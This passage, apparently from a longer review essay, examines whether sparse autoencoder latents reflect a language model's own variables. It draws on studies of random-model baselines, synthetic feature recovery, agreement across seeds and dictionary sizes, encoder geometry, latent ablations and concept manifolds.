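Researchers can build a random baseline by freezing parts of the SAE or by randomizing the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on models with random weights, then had another model describe the latents and score the descriptions. The latents were about as interpretable as those from trained models.

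A random model hasn't learned a task, but its hidden vectors still contain information about the words in the text. Latents found in those vectors can therefore correspond to recognizable kinds of text without being steps in any useful computation. The same may be true of an interpretable latent from a trained model.

### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial hidden vectors out of 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and level of sparsity. In the version of the data where all features were equally common, a top-K SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only three features, even though it reconstructed about 67% of the variance.

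Features in language probably vary a lot in how common they are. When Korznikov and colleagues gave the artificial features very different frequencies, the top-K SAE recovered 43% of them and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variance, and they recovered mainly the most common features.

The artificial features were active independently of one another, unlike most concepts in text. Still, the data had one correct list of features, and most of the SAEs missed nearly all of it, though this did not show in their reconstruction scores.

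### Different seeds and different sizes

Nobody has a correct list of a real language model's variables, but researchers can check whether different SAEs agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. When the SAEs had about 131,000 latents each and were trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents had a match in the other SAE. They suggest treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up the hidden vectors rather than as a list of what the model uses.

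Dictionary size also affects which latents an SAE finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some latents added information that the smaller SAE had missed, while others redescribed information it already captured and could replace its existing latents.

They also trained a second SAE on the directions the first had learned. A latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The latents in larger dictionaries were more specific but not more basic.

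### The case for stable features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that this disagreement is compatible with a single underlying list of features. They assume that every vector is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very large fixed list. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other list is as efficient, and any shorter list that describes every vector exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs.

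One condition is that the features' strengths vary freely. In the color example, "blue" and "square" always had the same strength, so the proof doesn't rule out a dictionary with a latent for "blue square". How well real features meet this condition is an open question.

The theory also predicts what happens when an SAE has too few latents. Let $p_i$ be how often feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the combined frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ latents and suitable sparsity should recover every feature for which

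$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

The tests used two models that turn each text into a single vector for search. About 70% of the latents in 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

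They also found that a latent for words that begin with "a" got worse as the SAE grew, but improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active latents, so too strict a sparsity setting may have caused some of the splitting. That would agree with the RAVEL results of Karvonen and colleagues.

These results don't contradict the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found. Most latents in a dictionary of 131,000 are rare, and the theory guarantees agreement only for common ones. The two studies also used different models. Paulo and Belrose changed the random seed, while the other study changed the dictionary's size or data.

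However, a feature can be stable without being one of the model's own variables. The search models' vectors are their final output, so no later layer uses them, and the experiments show only that the vectors' structure is reproducible.

### What each design can represent

Agreement between two SAEs is also weaker evidence if both have the same blind spots. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, derive such blind spots from the encoder's formula. In a standard SAE, latent $i$ is active on the set

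$$\{\,h : w_i^\top h + b_i > 0\,\}$$

which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A latent of this kind can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else.

If a model stores temperature along a straight line from cold to hot, a flat boundary that includes "lukewarm" must also include one end of the line, so no latent can be active for lukewarm alone. If the line bends into an arc, a flat boundary can separate the middle from both ends, and a latent for "lukewarm" is possible. Whether an SAE finds this concept therefore depends on the shape of the representation as well as on what the model uses.

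Top-K SAEs can separate concepts by angle even where a flat boundary fails, because their latents compete to be active. But they use the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some concepts in one dimension and others in two or more. They also designed an SAE that allows for concepts that a flat boundary can't separate and for concepts with different numbers of dimensions, and it found concepts that the other SAEs missed.

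These limits apply to single latents, but a DBM mask can combine several. For example, two latents with boundaries on either side of "lukewarm" could together identify it. The proof therefore explains misleading latents better than it explains low benchmark scores.

### Removing one latent at a time

Removing a latent is a more direct test of whether a model uses it. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, did this for latents that correspond to a single token (a word or part of a word). This is an easy case because the expected effect is clear. Without the latent, the model should give that token a lower score.

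Removing these latents lowered the token's score significantly more than removing controls in 178 of the 208 layers tested, but the effects were often small. About half of the 26,594 latents tested were for ordinary nouns, and only 13% of these noun latents changed the token's score by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of latents for numbers. Most of the latents have some influence, but calling them "necessary" overstates it.

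The results also depended on the SAE. In Gemma-3 1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with GemmaScope SAEs and in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK SAEs. After removal, the token's rank stayed close to its original value 91% of the time with GemmaScope and 68% with BatchTopK.

Cho and colleagues report an even larger contrast with LlamaScope, where the rank recovered at least 96% of the time. But their full-depth tests used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model, so this difference could come from the models. The comparison within Gemma-3 is more informative because the model is fixed. How much it relies on a word can't depend on which SAE is used, so at least one of the two SAEs misrepresents that reliance.

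Hoang and colleagues removed latents that DBM had selected for the country variable in RAVEL. The masks selected 12,900 of about 65,000 latents in a standard SAE (a fifth of the dictionary) and 2,828 in a top-K SAE. Many of these were active too rarely to analyze. Of the rest, only 5 of 7,715 in the standard SAE and 14 of 1,167 in the top-K SAE pushed the model's output scores in a consistent direction across prompts.

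This is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model with one latent, but it is weaker evidence about the model's own variables. Because later layers combine a city's country with the question in the prompt, removing even a perfect "France" latent would affect the prediction of different words after "Paris is in the country of" and "People in Paris speak". The number of selected latents is more worrying, although masks sometimes keep latents that make no difference.

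### What disagreement between dictionaries means

A model could still have a single native ontology despite these results. The artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues had exactly one correct list, and most SAEs still missed it, so SAEs can presumably produce different lists even when only one is correct.

Two dictionaries can also capture the same variable with different latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama-3.1 8B represents concepts such as days, ages and temperatures along curves. Moving a hidden vector along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday changes the model's output smoothly. An SAE can cover such a curve with latents that are each active on one stretch of it, and nothing determines where the stretches begin.

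For example, suppose that a concept lies on a circle, like the last digits in the addition studies. One SAE learns latents that point to 0°, 120° and 240°, and another, with a different seed, learns 60°, 180° and 300°. Both can rebuild every point exactly with at most two active latents. The closest latents in the two dictionaries are 60° apart, so their cosine similarity is

$$\cos 60^\circ = 0.5$$

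This is below the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match, so the comparison would find no shared latents, even though the two SAEs' latents span the same plane. If the later layers read that plane, then the native variable is the plane rather than any single latent in either dictionary. The mixture of factor analyzers, with its regions and local directions, is one attempt to learn larger units of this kind.

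Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs are usually messier than this, with some latents covering a small stretch and others contributing almost everywhere. They suggest looking for groups of latents that are active together or exclude one another.

Researchers could therefore compare what the latents do instead of which latents are selected. They could train SAEs with several seeds, fit a DBM mask for the same variable on each, and check whether the masks change the hidden vector in similar ways. If they did, the SAEs would have found the same variable but divided it differently among their latents. If the changes differed but worked equally well, even on new tasks, that would be much better evidence that the model has several equally good descriptions. The subject-verb circuits come closest to this, since SAE latents and plain neurons give equally small and faithful accounts. But nobody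 has shown that the two accounts are different, and groups of neurons might correspond to groups of latents.

The benchmark-bias explanation gets little support whether or not a model has a single ontology. If it doesn't, there is no special reason to treat an SAE's latents as the model's own variables, and it isn't a mistake to build a benchmark on another description, such as one that uses "continent". If it does, two SAEs that share only 30% of their latents can't both have listed the model's variables. Groups of latents might still capture native variables that single latents don't, but DBM can select groups, so this alone wouldn't explain a low score.
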